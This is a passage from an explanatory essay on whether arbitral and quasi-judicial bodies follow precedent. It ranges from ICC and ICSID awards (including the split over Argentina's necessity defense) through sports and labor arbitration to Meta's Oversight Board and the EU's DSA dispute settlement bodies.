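Commercial arbitration has ways other than citation to keep results similar. The ICC's Court, an administrative body despite its name, reviews draft awards. It can require changes of form and draw the arbitrators' attention to points of substance, but it must leave the decision on substance to them. Because the Court sees drafts that outsiders never see, it can warn a tribunal that its reasoning is incomplete or out of line with other awards. Any resulting consistency would not count as precedent under Weidemaier's test of observable relevance, because nobody outside the ICC can see what prompted a change.

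Arbitrators also rely on written guidelines. The International Bar Association's rules on taking evidence, first issued under that name in 1999, describe how a party can ask for the other side's documents, and its guidelines on conflicts of interest list situations that an arbitrator should disclose. Like the WIPO Overview, they are usually persuasive rather than binding, although parties can agree to adopt them. But committees of practitioners wrote them from experience, so readers cannot check them against a list of decisions as they can with the Overview.

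The UNIDROIT Principles are model rules for contract law from an intergovernmental institute in Rome. Finazzi (2011) counted 35 decisions that used them to interpret or supplement international uniform law, and 24 of these were arbitral awards. Finazzi adds that most decisions that refer to the Principles are awards, and that most of those awards remain unpublished. So arbitrators do more than judges to develop the Principles in practice, but other people can't read most of their awards.

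Repeat appointments probably matter too. Parties in large cases tend to choose from a small group of experienced arbitrators, and Weidemaier thought such a group could sustain precedent through memory alone.

The way parties choose arbitrators can also work against consistency. Weidemaier expected the market for arbitrators to encourage consistency where users of arbitration want a uniform rule. But in a commercial case each side nominates an arbitrator after the dispute arises, when it mainly wants to win. Although nominees must be impartial, a party that needs a narrow reading of a clause will look for someone who has favored narrow readings in articles or earlier cases.

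If 70 percent of experienced arbitrators read a clause broadly, a majority of three arbitrators drawn at random would adopt that reading in about 78 percent of cases. If each side instead nominates someone who shares its view, the nominees disagree and the president decides, so the figure falls to 70 percent. The panel is then no more consistent than a single arbitrator drawn at random. This is the extreme case, because real arbitrators can change their minds when they hear the evidence. But it shows why a clear majority opinion among arbitrators may not settle a question as firmly as it did among domain-name panelists.

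### The argument over publication

According to the Wolters Kluwer post, arbitrators rarely cite earlier awards mainly because few are published. A tribunal cannot tell whether a consistent solution exists if it sees only a few awards that an editor found interesting. The post therefore proposes a public database of complete awards, modeled on CLOUT, the UN's collection of decisions on the CISG and other trade-law texts. Before publishing an award, a secretariat would remove the parties' names and business secrets, wait some time and check that the parties did not object. The arbitrators' names would remain, because readers give more weight to an award by someone they respect. The post acknowledges that this might encourage some arbitrators to use awards to promote their own theories.

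The main objection to publishing awards is confidentiality, which companies may value because a dispute can reveal prices, technical failures or a quarrel with an important customer. The post replies that most arbitration statutes contain no general duty of confidentiality, and that redaction protects companies' legitimate interest in secrecy. It also argues that an award is partly a public act, since the business community has an interest in how arbitrators decide. But redaction works less well in a small industry, where readers who know that only two companies were building a particular kind of pipeline can identify the parties without seeing their names.

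Mondaq argues that publishing awards would not be useful. Because awards do not bind later tribunals and cannot be appealed, parties could still argue the same point again, and a bad award "will stand forever". Lawyers would also charge for reading them all. Publication would add to legal fees, but the UDRP shows that a wrong decision can lose its influence even without appeals. Its panels abandoned the *Octogen* reading by criticizing it in later published decisions. Arbitrators can correct awards in this way only if they can read them.

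It is unclear how many companies want publication. In the 2015 International Arbitration Survey, 64 percent of respondents favored publishing awards in redacted form or as summaries, but Mondaq points out that only 8 percent of respondents were in-house counsel and that the question also covered investment cases. A 2016 ICC report gives better evidence of demand from one industry. Some financial institutions told the ICC that the lack of precedent was a disadvantage of arbitration, and the report called precedents on standard documents such as the ISDA Master Agreement, which governs many derivatives trades, "critically important". It suggested that an industry could agree on a standard under which banks publish redacted awards. Mondaq responds that the bodies that draft these forms could add a clause requiring publication and had not done so. This is a strong argument against drafting bodies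 that complain about the lack of precedent. It proves less about individual banks, because a bank that added such a clause alone would expose its disputes while its competitors could read the awards without disclosing theirs.

Arbitral institutions have moved toward publishing awards at different speeds. In early 2018, according to Mondaq, the ICC published anonymized extracts from a small minority of awards, and the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) published none. Under a later ICC policy, awards made from 2019 onward may be published by default, normally after two years, unless a party objects. Christodoulou (2026), which compares the institutions' policies, lists the ICC as making publishable awards accessible, with procedures for objection and redaction. The Hong Kong International Arbitration Centre can publish an award if it is anonymized and no party objects. The LCIA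 still requires prior written consent from every party and from the tribunal, which rules out the implied consent after notice that the Wolters Kluwer post suggested relying on.

A right to object to publication can distort the published record as well as shrink it. Suppose a commodity trader uses the same clause in all its contracts, and wins six arbitrations over it and loses four. If the trader objects to publishing its losses and nobody objects to publishing its wins, a later tribunal will find six awards in its favor and none against. An arbitrator who gives weight to a consistent line of awards would then be following one that the trader helped create. Institutions could avoid this by publishing redacted awards without giving parties a veto, although some companies would respond by choosing another institution.

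### When an English court disagrees

English law partly makes up for the lack of appeals between arbitrators by letting a party appeal to the High Court on a question of English law arising from an award, unless the parties have agreed otherwise (section 69 of the Arbitration Act 1996). The ICC and LCIA rules exclude such appeals, so neither the importer nor the agent in the earlier example could bring one. Where the right to appeal remains, a party needs either the other side's consent or the court's permission. Parliament did not change section 69 when it amended the Act in 2025.

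An English court's ruling on a contract term outweighs any number of arbitral awards. Lord Donaldson, a senior English judge, wrote in the *Oltenia* case that a High Court decision "will bind all arbitrators" who face similar questions, whether or not the case came from arbitration, because the decision is part of English law. The Wolters Kluwer post on England gives a hypothetical example in which tribunals read a term the same way for years, until a party appeals the latest award and the judge reads it differently. Arbitrators applying English law would then have to stop following the earlier awards.

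*Seatrade v. Hakan Agro* (2018) is a similar example on a smaller scale. A contract for the use of a ship promised an "always accessible" berth, and the question was whether the ship must be able to leave the berth as well as reach it. The arbitrators thought that the promise covered only arrival. The judge considered several published awards on similar terms, explained why he disagreed with the arbitrators and held that it covered departure too. Weidemaier had suggested that judges should engage with awards in this way, as persuasive precedent.

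How often this happens depends on which cases reach the courts. Lord Thomas, then head of the English judiciary, complained in a 2016 lecture that arbitration was taking too many cases away from them. People in construction, shipping, insurance and commodities had told him they were concerned about the lack of case law on standard contracts. Mondaq doubted that businesses, as opposed to their lawyers, shared this concern.

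The test for permission to appeal favors the disputes that worried him. A court will ordinarily hear an appeal only if the award is obviously wrong, but if the question is of general public importance, serious doubt about the award is enough. A question about the wording of a widely used contract is much more likely to qualify for the lower standard than one about a clause two companies wrote for themselves. So English judges are most likely to replace a line of awards with their own ruling on standard contracts, where arbitrators have the most reason to build one. Tribunals that apply another country's law to the same wording need not follow the English ruling.

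## Investment, sports and labor arbitration: tribunals that cite one another

Foreign investors bring many of their claims against governments at ICSID. Its founding convention rules out appeals to the courts, so no national court can replace a line of ICSID awards with its own ruling, as an English judge can with commercial awards. ICSID tribunals cite one another far more often than commercial arbitrators do, and on some questions they have built a settled case law. On others they have read the same awards and reached opposite results, even about one country's response to a single crisis.

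### How an investor sues a state

In the 1990s CMS, an American energy company, bought almost 30 percent of TGN, which ran gas pipelines in Argentina. The government had promised that pipeline companies could set their charges in dollars, convert them to pesos when they billed customers, and raise them in line with American producer prices. The law then fixed the peso at one dollar. In January 2002, during an economic collapse, Argentina ended that link and converted the charges at one peso to the dollar. The peso soon lost more than two-thirds of its value, and TGN's income in dollars fell with it.

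Weidemaier explains that an ICSID member state must arbitrate only if it also consents, in a contract, a statute or a treaty. CMS relied on a 1991 investment treaty in which the United States and Argentina each agreed in advance to arbitrate with the other's investors. It filed its claim in 2001, after Argentina had suspended the price adjustments, and later expanded the claim to cover the emergency law. In such a case each side normally appoints one arbitrator, and ICSID's chairman chooses the president if the parties cannot agree on one. The tribunal ruled in 2003 that it had jurisdiction. In May 2005 it held that Argentina had denied CMS the "fair and equitable treatment" the treaty guaranteed, and ordered it to pay $133.2 million.

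That award bound only Argentina and CMS. Every ICSID member must enforce an award of money as if its own courts had made it, but the law may protect a state's property from seizure. Weidemaier thinks states comply mainly because refusing would damage their reputation.

### How often the tribunals cite one another

Jeffery Commission (2007), in *Precedent in Investment Treaty Arbitration*, recorded the sources that tribunals cited in 207 public decisions issued since 1972. Of the 94 ICSID decisions in his tables for 1990 through 2006, 73 (77.7 percent) cited at least one earlier ICSID decision. The share rose from 24 of 41 through 2001 to 49 of 53 from 2002 on. In the survey of ICC commercial awards, only about 15 percent cited another award.

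Citations increased partly because more decisions were available, since a tribunal in 1990 had only a handful of ICSID decisions to cite. But tribunals also cited more decisions each time. In 2001, ICSID decisions of all kinds cited between two and three earlier ones on average, and those on jurisdiction cited 11 to 13 on average in each year from 2004 to 2006. Investment tribunals outside ICSID went from citing about two treaty decisions per award in 2002 to 18 in 2006. Weidemaier reports Gibson and Drahozal's finding that nearly 45 percent of ICSID awards on the merits between 1986 and 2006 cited the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up in 1981.

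Early tribunals were unsure whether earlier decisions counted as precedent. In *Amco v. Indonesia* (1983), both parties argued from a decision in *Holiday Inns v. Morocco*, ICSID's first case, although ICSID had not published it. The tribunal said its ruling did not contradict that precedent, "to the extent to which it is a precedent". Twenty years later the CMS tribunal considered 12 ICSID cases in its decision on jurisdiction and remarked that they made its task easier. The tribunal in *Gas Natural v. Argentina* (2005) was more cautious. It reached its own conclusions before comparing them with other awards, and reported that it had found none to the contrary.

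Argentina, which faced dozens of claims, objected in *AES v. Argentina* (2005) that tribunals could harm the integrity of the whole system by repeating earlier decisions without examining differences of fact and law. Commission agrees that careless use of awards is a danger, and adds that tribunals often cite awards as common-law judges cite cases, but do not separate the ruling from passing remarks as those judges do.

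All three of Weidemaier's conditions for precedent hold at ICSID. Tribunals give reasons, and enough awards circulate for lawyers to argue from them, although *The Investment Treaty Arbitration Review* counts incomplete publication as an obstacle to a system of precedent. Investment treaties share short, general phrases for their main protections, so an award on one treaty helps to fill gaps in others. Weidemaier gives most weight to the third condition, arbitrators' standing as makers of law. Many ICSID arbitrators are also professors or represent clients in other investment cases. They could argue in articles that tribunals ought to be consistent, then write the same view into their awards.

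### Where citation brought agreement

Kaufmann-Kohler, in *Is Consistency a Myth?*, cites the distinction between contract claims and treaty claims as an example of true jurisprudence constante. If a government department stops paying a foreign builder, it has broken its contract, but the state has not necessarily violated an investment treaty. A treaty claim must meet the treaty's own standard. An ICSID annulment committee stated this clearly in *Vivendi v. Argentina* in 2002, and about a dozen later tribunals repeated and applied it. Those tribunals were free to disagree, so the committee's statement prevailed because it persuaded them.

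Tribunals also converged on parts of the "fair and equitable treatment" standard. After *Mondev v. United States* (2002), they agreed that a state can violate it without acting in bad faith, and they gave weight to the investor's legitimate expectations. Both changes made the standard more demanding than it had been in the 1920s. Consistent rulings would have done little to reassure a state that lost under the newer reading, especially if it already believed that arbitrators favored investors.

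Other clauses have divided tribunals from the start. Under an umbrella clause, a state promises to keep its commitments to investors, and some tribunals take this to mean that breaking a contract also violates the treaty. The Swiss inspection company SGS brought cases against Pakistan and the Philippines. In 2003 the Pakistan tribunal read the clause narrowly. About six months later the Philippines tribunal considered that decision, disagreed with it and pointed out that international law has no doctrine of precedent and no hierarchy of tribunals.

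### One crisis and two answers

LG&E, another American energy company, owned shares in three Argentine gas distributors. It sued under the same treaty as CMS, over essentially the same measures. In both cases Argentina argued that it had acted out of necessity and therefore owed nothing.

The defense had two possible sources. Article XI of the treaty allows measures necessary to maintain public order or protect a state's essential security interests. Customary international law, the unwritten law that states follow as binding, excuses a breach only if the breach was the sole way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. A state that contributed substantially to the danger cannot use this defense. In October 2006, about 17 months after the CMS award, the LG&E tribunal accepted the defense that the CMS tribunal had rejected.

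| | CMS tribunal, 2005 | LG&E tribunal, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| How severe was the crisis? | Severe, but short of total economic and social collapse | Severe enough to threaten Argentina's political and economic survival |
| Could Argentina have acted differently? | Yes, so its measures were not the only way | It had to act, and a general emergency law was a legitimate response |
| Did Argentina help to cause the crisis? | Yes, substantially, although outside causes also played a part | The investors had not proved that it did |
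| How did Article XI relate to customary law? | The tribunal judged Article XI by the customary test | The tribunal applied Article XI first and found support in customary law |
| Result | No excuse, and damages of $133.2 million | An excuse from December 1, 2001 to April 26, 2003, and damages of $57.4 million for losses outside that period |

The tribunals disagreed about the facts as well as the law, but two legal choices explain much of the difference in their results. If a measure must be the only way to meet a danger, the defense will almost always fail in an economic crisis, because economists can nearly always suggest another policy. The LG&E tribunal asked in effect whether Argentina could have avoided acting at all, a much easier test to pass. It also expected the investors to prove that Argentina had contributed to the crisis, while the CMS tribunal counted the government's past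 policies against it.

Later tribunals knew about the conflict but did not resolve it. The tribunal in *Enron v. Argentina* rejected the defense in May 2007. That September, the tribunal in *Sempra v. Argentina* explicitly compared the three earlier decisions and sided with *CMS* and *Enron* because it too was not persuaded that the crisis had been serious enough. Its citations showed which side it had taken, but they gave the next tribunal no better way to choose.

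By the end of 2007, four tribunals had rejected Argentina's necessity defense and one had accepted it. Kaufmann-Kohler calls this count misleading because the same arbitrator, Francisco Orrego Vicuña, chaired three of the four tribunals that rejected it (*CMS*, *Enron* and *Sempra*). The fourth decision, *BG Group v. Argentina*, came from a tribunal outside ICSID. An arbitrator who relies on the number of decisions on one side should therefore check how many different arbitrators wrote them.

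Shared membership did not produce agreement either. Francisco Rezek sat on the CMS and LG&E tribunals, and Albert Jan van den Berg sat on the LG&E tribunal and later the Enron tribunal, so each signed decisions on both sides of the question. They may have heard different evidence or deferred to different colleagues. Either way, Commission's suggestion that regular contact gives investment arbitrators an esprit de corps does not explain these results.

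### What an annulment committee can correct

The losing party in an ICSID case can ask for a new committee of three people to annul the award. The convention allows annulment on only five grounds:

- ICSID did not constitute the tribunal properly.
- The tribunal manifestly exceeded its powers.
- An arbitrator was corrupt.
- The tribunal seriously departed from a fundamental rule of procedure.
- The award does not state the reasons on which it rests.

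A mistake about the law is not a listed ground for annulment. A committee also cannot replace a tribunal's decision with its own, so after an annulment the investor has to start again before a new tribunal.

Argentina applied for annulment of the CMS award, and the committee ruled in September 2007. It found that the tribunal had confused Article XI with the customary defense. A measure covered by Article XI does not breach the treaty, whereas the customary defense matters only once a tribunal has found a breach. The committee said it would have had to reconsider this part of the award if it had been a court of appeal. But the tribunal had applied Article XI, however badly, and so had not manifestly exceeded its powers. The committee annulled only the finding on the umbrella clause, which the tribunal had not properly explained, and Argentina still owed the $133.2 million.

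The committee's criticism had more effect on other cases. In *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2008), the tribunal kept Article XI separate from customary law, as the committee had done, and accepted Argentina's defense for most of the measures in dispute. In June 2010 another committee annulled the whole Sempra award because the tribunal had judged Article XI by the customary test and so, in the committee's view, had failed to apply the treaty at all. The CMS tribunal had made much the same mistake, but CMS kept its award. A month after the Sempra decision, a third committee annulled the necessity findings in *Enron*.

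This outcome supports Kaufmann-Kohler's earlier judgment that annulment can do little to make decisions consistent. Committees, like tribunals, change from case to case, and they can disagree about when a mistake is serious enough to count as an excess of power.

### Is consistency worth pursuing?

Kaufmann-Kohler argues that law must be predictable to count as law, and that decision-makers have a special duty to be consistent in new areas of law. In her view, a tribunal should therefore follow a consistent line of cases unless it has compelling reasons to depart from it. She presided over the tribunal in *Saipem v. Bangladesh*, which adopted almost the same principle in its 2007 decision. She accepts that reasonable people may doubt whether the principle can work when no institution links the tribunals.

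Jurisprudence constante is least useful when tribunals disagree. An arbitrator on the Enron tribunal in early 2007 who wanted to follow a consistent line on necessity would have found one ICSID decision on each side. The principle can protect an existing consensus, such as the one on contract claims, but it gives no direction to the second or third tribunal to face an issue.

Others would tolerate more disagreement. Jan Paulsson, an arbitrator, expected good awards to "chase the bad" over time, as lawyers cite the better reasoning and drop the rest. Commission thinks that investment law can withstand well-reasoned disagreements, provided that scholars and lawyers criticize new awards much more openly. Susan Franck, a law professor, has warned that inconsistent awards threaten the system's legitimacy, but she notes that a little inconsistency lets parties challenge principles that may be wrong.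 Kaufmann-Kohler replies that some disagreements are too basic to fade with time.

On necessity, both views were partly right. Later decision-makers discredited the CMS tribunal's reasoning, but this took until 2010 and gave Argentina no relief from the CMS award. A strict duty to follow the first decision would have made the outcome worse, since that was the decision the committee criticized.

### The UN talks on an appeals body

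Governments have also looked to new institutions to make investment awards more consistent. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, named the "absence of consistent jurisprudence" as one of three core concerns behind its interest in reforming investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS), according to the April 2026 concept paper *Precedent in ISDS*. A UNCITRAL working group took up the subject in late 2017. Delegates have discussed a permanent investment court and an appeals body, which could stand alone or form the upper level of that court. In spring 2026, the ninth year of the talks, investors and states still had no multilateral body to which they could appeal an award.

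A permanent body could follow its own past decisions. *Precedent in ISDS* quotes a description of the International Court of Justice as having largely adopted the substance of precedent without the rigid doctrine. But this benefit depends on having a single permanent body. Hans Smit, an American arbitration scholar, warned that appeals to panels chosen case by case might only add another layer of inconsistency. If only some states joined a permanent appeals body, tribunals could also develop two lines of case law on similarly worded treaties.

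Some conflicts would need a different remedy. Ronald Lauder, an American, and a Dutch company through which he had invested in Czech television sued the Czech Republic over the same events under different treaties. In September 2001 one tribunal awarded Lauder no damages, and ten days later the other found the state liable to the company, which eventually won a very large sum. Ian Laird and Rebecca Askew, two lawyers who studied the case, concluded that the main problem was the failure to hear the claims together rather than the lack of an appeal.

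A binding interpretation can also be hard to undo. If an appeals body read a treaty in a way that neither government intended, the governments would have to amend the treaty or leave the system to escape that reading. Weidemaier suggests this may explain why some states have hesitated. Governments that complain about unpredictable tribunals may still prefer them to a predictable one they cannot correct.

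### Sports: one institution and a shared rulebook

The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), in Lausanne, hears appeals from decisions of sports federations. An athlete banned for doping can bring her case to a panel, normally of three arbitrators, which examines the facts and the law afresh. She accepts this procedure as a condition of competing. Both sides must choose their arbitrators from CAS's list, and in appeals CAS appoints the president of the panel. CAS's director general sees each award before the arbitrators sign it and may draw their attention to questions of principle. A party can challenge the award before Switzerland's highest court, but only on narrow grounds.

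According to Christodoulou, only one in six Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) awards from 1986 to 2003 cited earlier cases, but nearly every award after 2003 cited earlier CAS awards. In a 2004 case about the American sprinter Jerome Young, the panel wrote that CAS has no principle of binding precedent but that panels will naturally try to reach the same conclusion as earlier panels on matters of law. The timing suggests that one cause was the World Anti-Doping Code, which took effect in 2004 and gave most sports the same doping rules, so an award about a cyclist became directly useful in a case about a swimmer.

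The Code allowed shorter bans for athletes who were less at fault, but did not explain how to measure fault. In *Cilic v. ITF* (2013), a CAS panel divided the possible two-year ban into three bands: up to 8 months for light fault, 8 to 16 for normal fault and 16 to 24 for significant fault. The tennis player Marin Cilic had taken a glucose tablet that his mother bought at a pharmacy, and the panel cut his ban from 9 months to 4. Later panels adopted the bands and adapted them when the Code changed.

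Weidemaier mentions sports arbitration only briefly, but his second condition seems to explain most of the change. National courts rarely rule on degrees of fault in doping, so a panel that wants to treat two athletes alike has to look at other panels' decisions. CAS was already a standing institution with a specialist list before 2003, when citations were still rare, which suggests that those features were not enough without shared rules to interpret. Once panels began to agree, CAS's role in appointing presidents and reviewing drafts probably helped keep them in agreement. That role also gives CAS considerable influence over which reading prevails, a disadvantage for athletes who think that the reading favors federations.

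### Labor arbitration: agreement with fewer citations

When an American company fires a worker who belongs to a union, the union can usually take the case to an arbitrator whom both sides choose. In most union contracts, the employer promises to discipline workers only for "just cause", and the union agrees not to strike during the contract in return for arbitration. The contract seldom defines just cause. Courts have rarely had to define it either, because few nonunion workers have a similar right.

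Labor arbitrators worked out for themselves what counts as "just cause" for disciplining a worker. In *Enterprise Wire* (1966), the arbitrator Carroll Daugherty listed seven questions, including whether the employer had warned the worker, investigated fairly and punished others equally. Many arbitrators used his list or something like it, and others criticized it as too mechanical. In 1960, the US Supreme Court had described union contracts as creating a new common law of a particular industry or plant. When publishers began to print awards in the 1940s, some people in the field objected, but most later accepted the practice. *The Common Law of the Workplace*, a reference book by members of the profession, now summarizes the resulting principles.

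It is less clear how much arbitrators rely on individual awards. Levinson's *Arbitral Reliance on "Precedent"* (2024) reports that labor arbitrators rely on earlier awards in fewer than 17 percent of disputes, whereas 41 percent of the published labor awards in Weidemaier's sample cited at least one. Some of the gap may come from definitions, because an arbitrator can cite an award without relying on it. Publication probably matters too, because Weidemaier's awards came from a publisher that printed only those it considered of general interest, with the parties' consent. He doubted that this selection explained much, since more than half of the awards cited no earlier award, but Levinson's lower figure suggests that it may have.

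Levinson concludes that "precedent" may be the wrong word for earlier labor awards, because arbitrators treat them as helpful information and feel no need to find similar cases or lean toward the same result. Yet arbitrators tend to read basic terms such as just cause in similar ways, because continuity helps unions and employers understand what they have agreed. *Is Labor Arbitration Lawless?* finds that the vast majority of labor awards cite no statute, court decision or secondary source. Some scholars believe that arbitrators follow principles they know but do not cite, which Weidemaier's test would not count as precedent.

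ICSID tribunals cite more awards than labor arbitrators do, yet they still disagree about necessity, while labor arbitrators largely agree about just cause. One likely reason is that unions and employers return to arbitration repeatedly and can change an unwelcome rule when they next negotiate a contract. An investor and a foreign government may meet in arbitration just once, and only the two states that signed the treaty can change it.

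Labor arbitration meets two of Weidemaier's conditions for precedent, a gap to fill and accepted authority to fill it. Neither condition holds in his counterexample, arbitration between American employers and individual nonunion workers, where many claims rest on statutes that courts regularly interpret.

When Weidemaier excluded discrimination cases, about half of the employment awards cited some precedent, almost exactly the same share as in labor arbitration. But among the awards in his full sample that cited precedent, nearly all of the employment awards cited only court decisions, compared with about 15 percent of the labor awards. Employment arbitrators have a practical reason to prefer court decisions. The winner may need a court to enforce the award, and Weidemaier expects arbitrators to write awards that a court will regard as legitimate.

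## Appeals against content moderation: Meta's Oversight Board and the EU's settlement bodies

Unions and employers have to agree on new wording to change how arbitrators read "just cause", whereas a social media company writes and applies its own rules on what people may post, and can rewrite them on its own after losing a dispute. Two private systems let outsiders review how such companies apply their rules. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, created the Oversight Board for its own platforms. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users take disputes to independent settlement bodies.

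*The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* (Chu, 2026) describes Meta's Oversight Board and the EU's settlement bodies as responses to public distrust of platforms' decisions. The Board is a single institution that chooses a few cases to decide, while the EU has several competing bodies that each decide whatever cases users bring within their field.

### What a Board decision binds

In 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of a structure "almost like a Supreme Court", according to Lawfare. Meta pays for the Board through a trust. The trustees appoint members for three-year terms and may not remove them because of their decisions.

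A user who has exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review Meta's decision to remove her post or to leave up a post she reported. Meta can also refer cases. Unlike an arbitral tribunal, the Board chooses which cases to hear, and it looks for those most likely to guide later decisions and policies. A panel of members then decides whether Meta acted consistently with its content policies and values, paying particular attention to human rights norms that protect free expression.

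Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), earlier decisions "will have precedential value and should be viewed as highly persuasive" when the facts, the applicable policies or other factors are substantially similar. In *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019), Facebook had said it expected panels "in general, to defer to past decisions". Deferring suggests following a decision despite doubts about it, whereas a panel can find an argument highly persuasive and still reject it. Neither document specifies what would justify departing from an earlier decision.

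The Board also has a check that UDRP providers and ICSID lack. Panels ordinarily circulate their decisions to all members before publication, and a majority of the whole Board can send a case to a new panel. Members who wrote an earlier decision can therefore object if a later panel ignores it. But the Board may keep the membership of each panel secret. Outsiders then cannot count how many different people decided a line of cases, which Kaufmann-Kohler was able to do for the Argentine necessity awards.

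Meta must carry out the Board's ruling on the post in question unless that would break the law. If Meta finds "identical content with parallel context" elsewhere, it has to consider whether applying the ruling there is technically and operationally feasible. Any wider effect depends on the Board's policy recommendations, which Meta must consider and answer publicly but need not adopt.

The Board's breast cancer decision of January 2021 shows how quickly the obligation weakens as cases become less similar. Automated systems had removed a Brazilian user's Instagram post showing symptoms of the disease, although the nudity rules allowed such pictures for raising awareness. The Board ruled that the post should stay up. If someone else had posted the same pictures for the same purpose, Meta would have had to look into restoring them. The ruling would not have helped a third user with different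 pictures, who could have benefited only from the Board's recommendation that Meta improve its automated detection. Meta claims on an undated page that it has implemented every decision and most recommendations.

### Whether later panels followed earlier ones

Facebook restored the breast cancer post after the Board selected the case, then argued that nothing was left to decide. The panel rejected this argument because the charter required the user and Facebook to disagree only at the point when she exhausted the company's appeals, and because she was still owed an explanation. If Facebook had won this point, it could have avoided any unwelcome precedent by reversing its decision once the Board had selected a case.

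The same question arose again in July 2021, in a case about an Instagram post on the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Facebook again admitted its mistake after the Board selected the case. The panel decided it anyway, and found that for three years the company had mislaid an internal instruction that would have protected such posts.

In 2023 the Board began issuing short summary decisions in some cases where Meta reverses itself, and the bylaws of the Oversight Board (2025) still provide for them. The Board states that these decisions have no precedential value. A concession by Meta therefore does not stop the Board from ruling, but it may now lead to a ruling that later panels need not weigh.

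Agreement on this question is weak evidence of how panels treat speech, because all Board members have an interest in protecting the Board's powers. The Board's early decisions on slurs are a better test. In 2021 it upheld the removal of two posts, one that used a slur against Azerbaijanis and one that used a South African racial slur. In 2022 it restored a post that displayed Arabic slurs against effeminate men to reclaim them. Meta's rules banned slurs but made an exception for reclaiming them, so the 2022 panel could restore the post without departing from the earlier decisions.

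CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights law, describes a Board decision against a post comparing ethnic Serbs to rats as establishing a "binding or persuasive precedent", but under the charter the precedent can only be persuasive.

Consistency among Board decisions also affects few users directly. By the Board's count, it received over a million appeals between October 2020 and the end of 2021 and published 20 decisions in 2021, or about one for every 50,000 appeals. Whether two users with similar posts are treated the same depends almost entirely on Meta's moderators and software.

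### The EU's settlement bodies

Under Article 21 of the DSA, national regulators certify private or public bodies to settle disputes between users and platforms. The ODS Network, which represents out-of-court dispute settlement (ODS) bodies, had ten members from eight countries in May 2026. Users can choose any body whose certification covers the dispute and the language, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*. They usually pay little or nothing, and the platform pays all the fees if they win. They can also go to court at any stage, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Article 21 Out of Court Dispute Settlement Guidance and Application Form* (2024). Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but do not have to follow their decisions.

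Appeals Centre Europe, which Ireland's regulator certified, checks a platform's decisions against the platform's own policies and interprets any exceptions with reference to human rights. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, in which the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions but could review the content in only 2,907 of them. In the other 7,378, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre ruled for the user by default.

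Users sent more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts, and more than 5,000 were eligible. Platforms supplied the relevant content for fewer than 150 of the eligible requests.

Under the UDRP, panels issue a reasoned decision even when the respondent defaults, and later panels can cite it. But when a platform withholds the content from an EU settlement body, the user formally wins and the body doesn't explain whether the suspension was justified. Platforms can therefore prevent case law on suspensions from developing, whether or not they intend to.

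### Why the bodies' overturn rates differ

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the first reports from five bodies. Two of the researchers work for User Rights, a German body that found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of the proceedings it concluded in 2025, and in 72.1 percent of those that involved a substantive review. Appeals Centre Europe ruled for users in 88 percent of cases including defaults, and in 59 percent of the cases where it reviewed the content. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025 the bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of closed cases.

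The gap between 59 and 72 percent could mean that User Rights is stricter with platforms or that the two bodies receive different disputes. Appeals Centre Europe's results vary widely by subject. The table gives the share of reviewed decisions in which the Centre overturned the platform, with the number reviewed in brackets.

| Policy area | Platform left the content up | Platform removed the content |
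|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 70% (1,433) | 45% (77) |
| Violence and crime | 75% (183) | 60% (20) |
| Harassment and bullying | 37% (79) | 43% (40) |
| Restricted goods | 0% (19) | 65% (100) |

For misinformation that platforms had left up, the overturn rate was 31 percent across 310 cases. At these rates, a body with nine hate speech complaints for every one about misinformation would overturn about 66 percent, and a body with an even split about 51 percent. As with the UDRP, overall win rates cannot show which body is more generous.

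Disputes that reached two bodies would allow a better comparison. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026) treats duplicate filings as a low or medium priority and argues that only the platform can reliably spot them. If platforms reported the duplicates they found, researchers could see how often two bodies decided differently on the same post.

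### Choosing a body, and attempts to coordinate

The settlement bodies depend on fees, mainly from platforms, but users choose which body hears a dispute. A body that often rules for users could therefore attract more disputes and more income, much as a UDRP provider could by pleasing trademark owners. Organizations that file in bulk would be the most likely to notice such a pattern. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed more than 1,000 disputes brought by three groups that campaign against online hate, all over content that platforms had left up, and the groups won 68 percent.

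As safeguards, settlement bodies must be financially independent of both sides, their members' pay must not depend on the outcome, and regulators can revoke their certification. A user who wants a post restored also has less reason to seek out a body that tends to favor users if the platform ignores its rulings.

MLex's *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity* reports that Google, Meta and TikTok have complained that the system could be inconsistent and open to abuse. Platforms pay for the system and lose most of its cases, so they have an interest in criticising it. But *The New Era of Online Platform Dispute Settlement* (2026) also warns that procedural differences between the bodies could produce inconsistent outcomes, and proposes common standards. The ODS Network replies that the figures so far show no worrying pattern of abuse. This does not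 address inconsistency, because honest users can also get different results from different bodies.

The bodies coordinate mostly on procedure. In its paper, the ODS Network asks regulators to settle which disputes qualify and what information platforms must hand over, but it does not ask members to consider one another's decisions. Some basic questions about the standard of review are also open. Gradoni and Ortolani (2025), in *Applicable Law in Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement*, discuss which law the bodies should apply. Participants in a workshop described in DSA Observatory's *Expert insights* discussed whether, when and how the bodies should apply fundamental rights. So one body might uphold a removal because the platform followed its rule, while another might overturn it because the rule restricted too much speech.

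User Rights publishes anonymized decisions. In 2024 it also set up an academic advisory board to help develop standards for the new settlement bodies (Verfassungsblog 2024). MLex's *EU online content dispute bodies should increase transparency, expert panel says* (2025) reports that the board recommended that all the bodies publish anonymized decisions, but warned against rigid templates. Appeals Centre Europe plans to give the parties fuller reasons, and leaves general observations about policy out of its decisions. Bodies that do not publish reasoned decisions do not meet Weidemaier's first condition for precedent.

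### When one party can rewrite the rules

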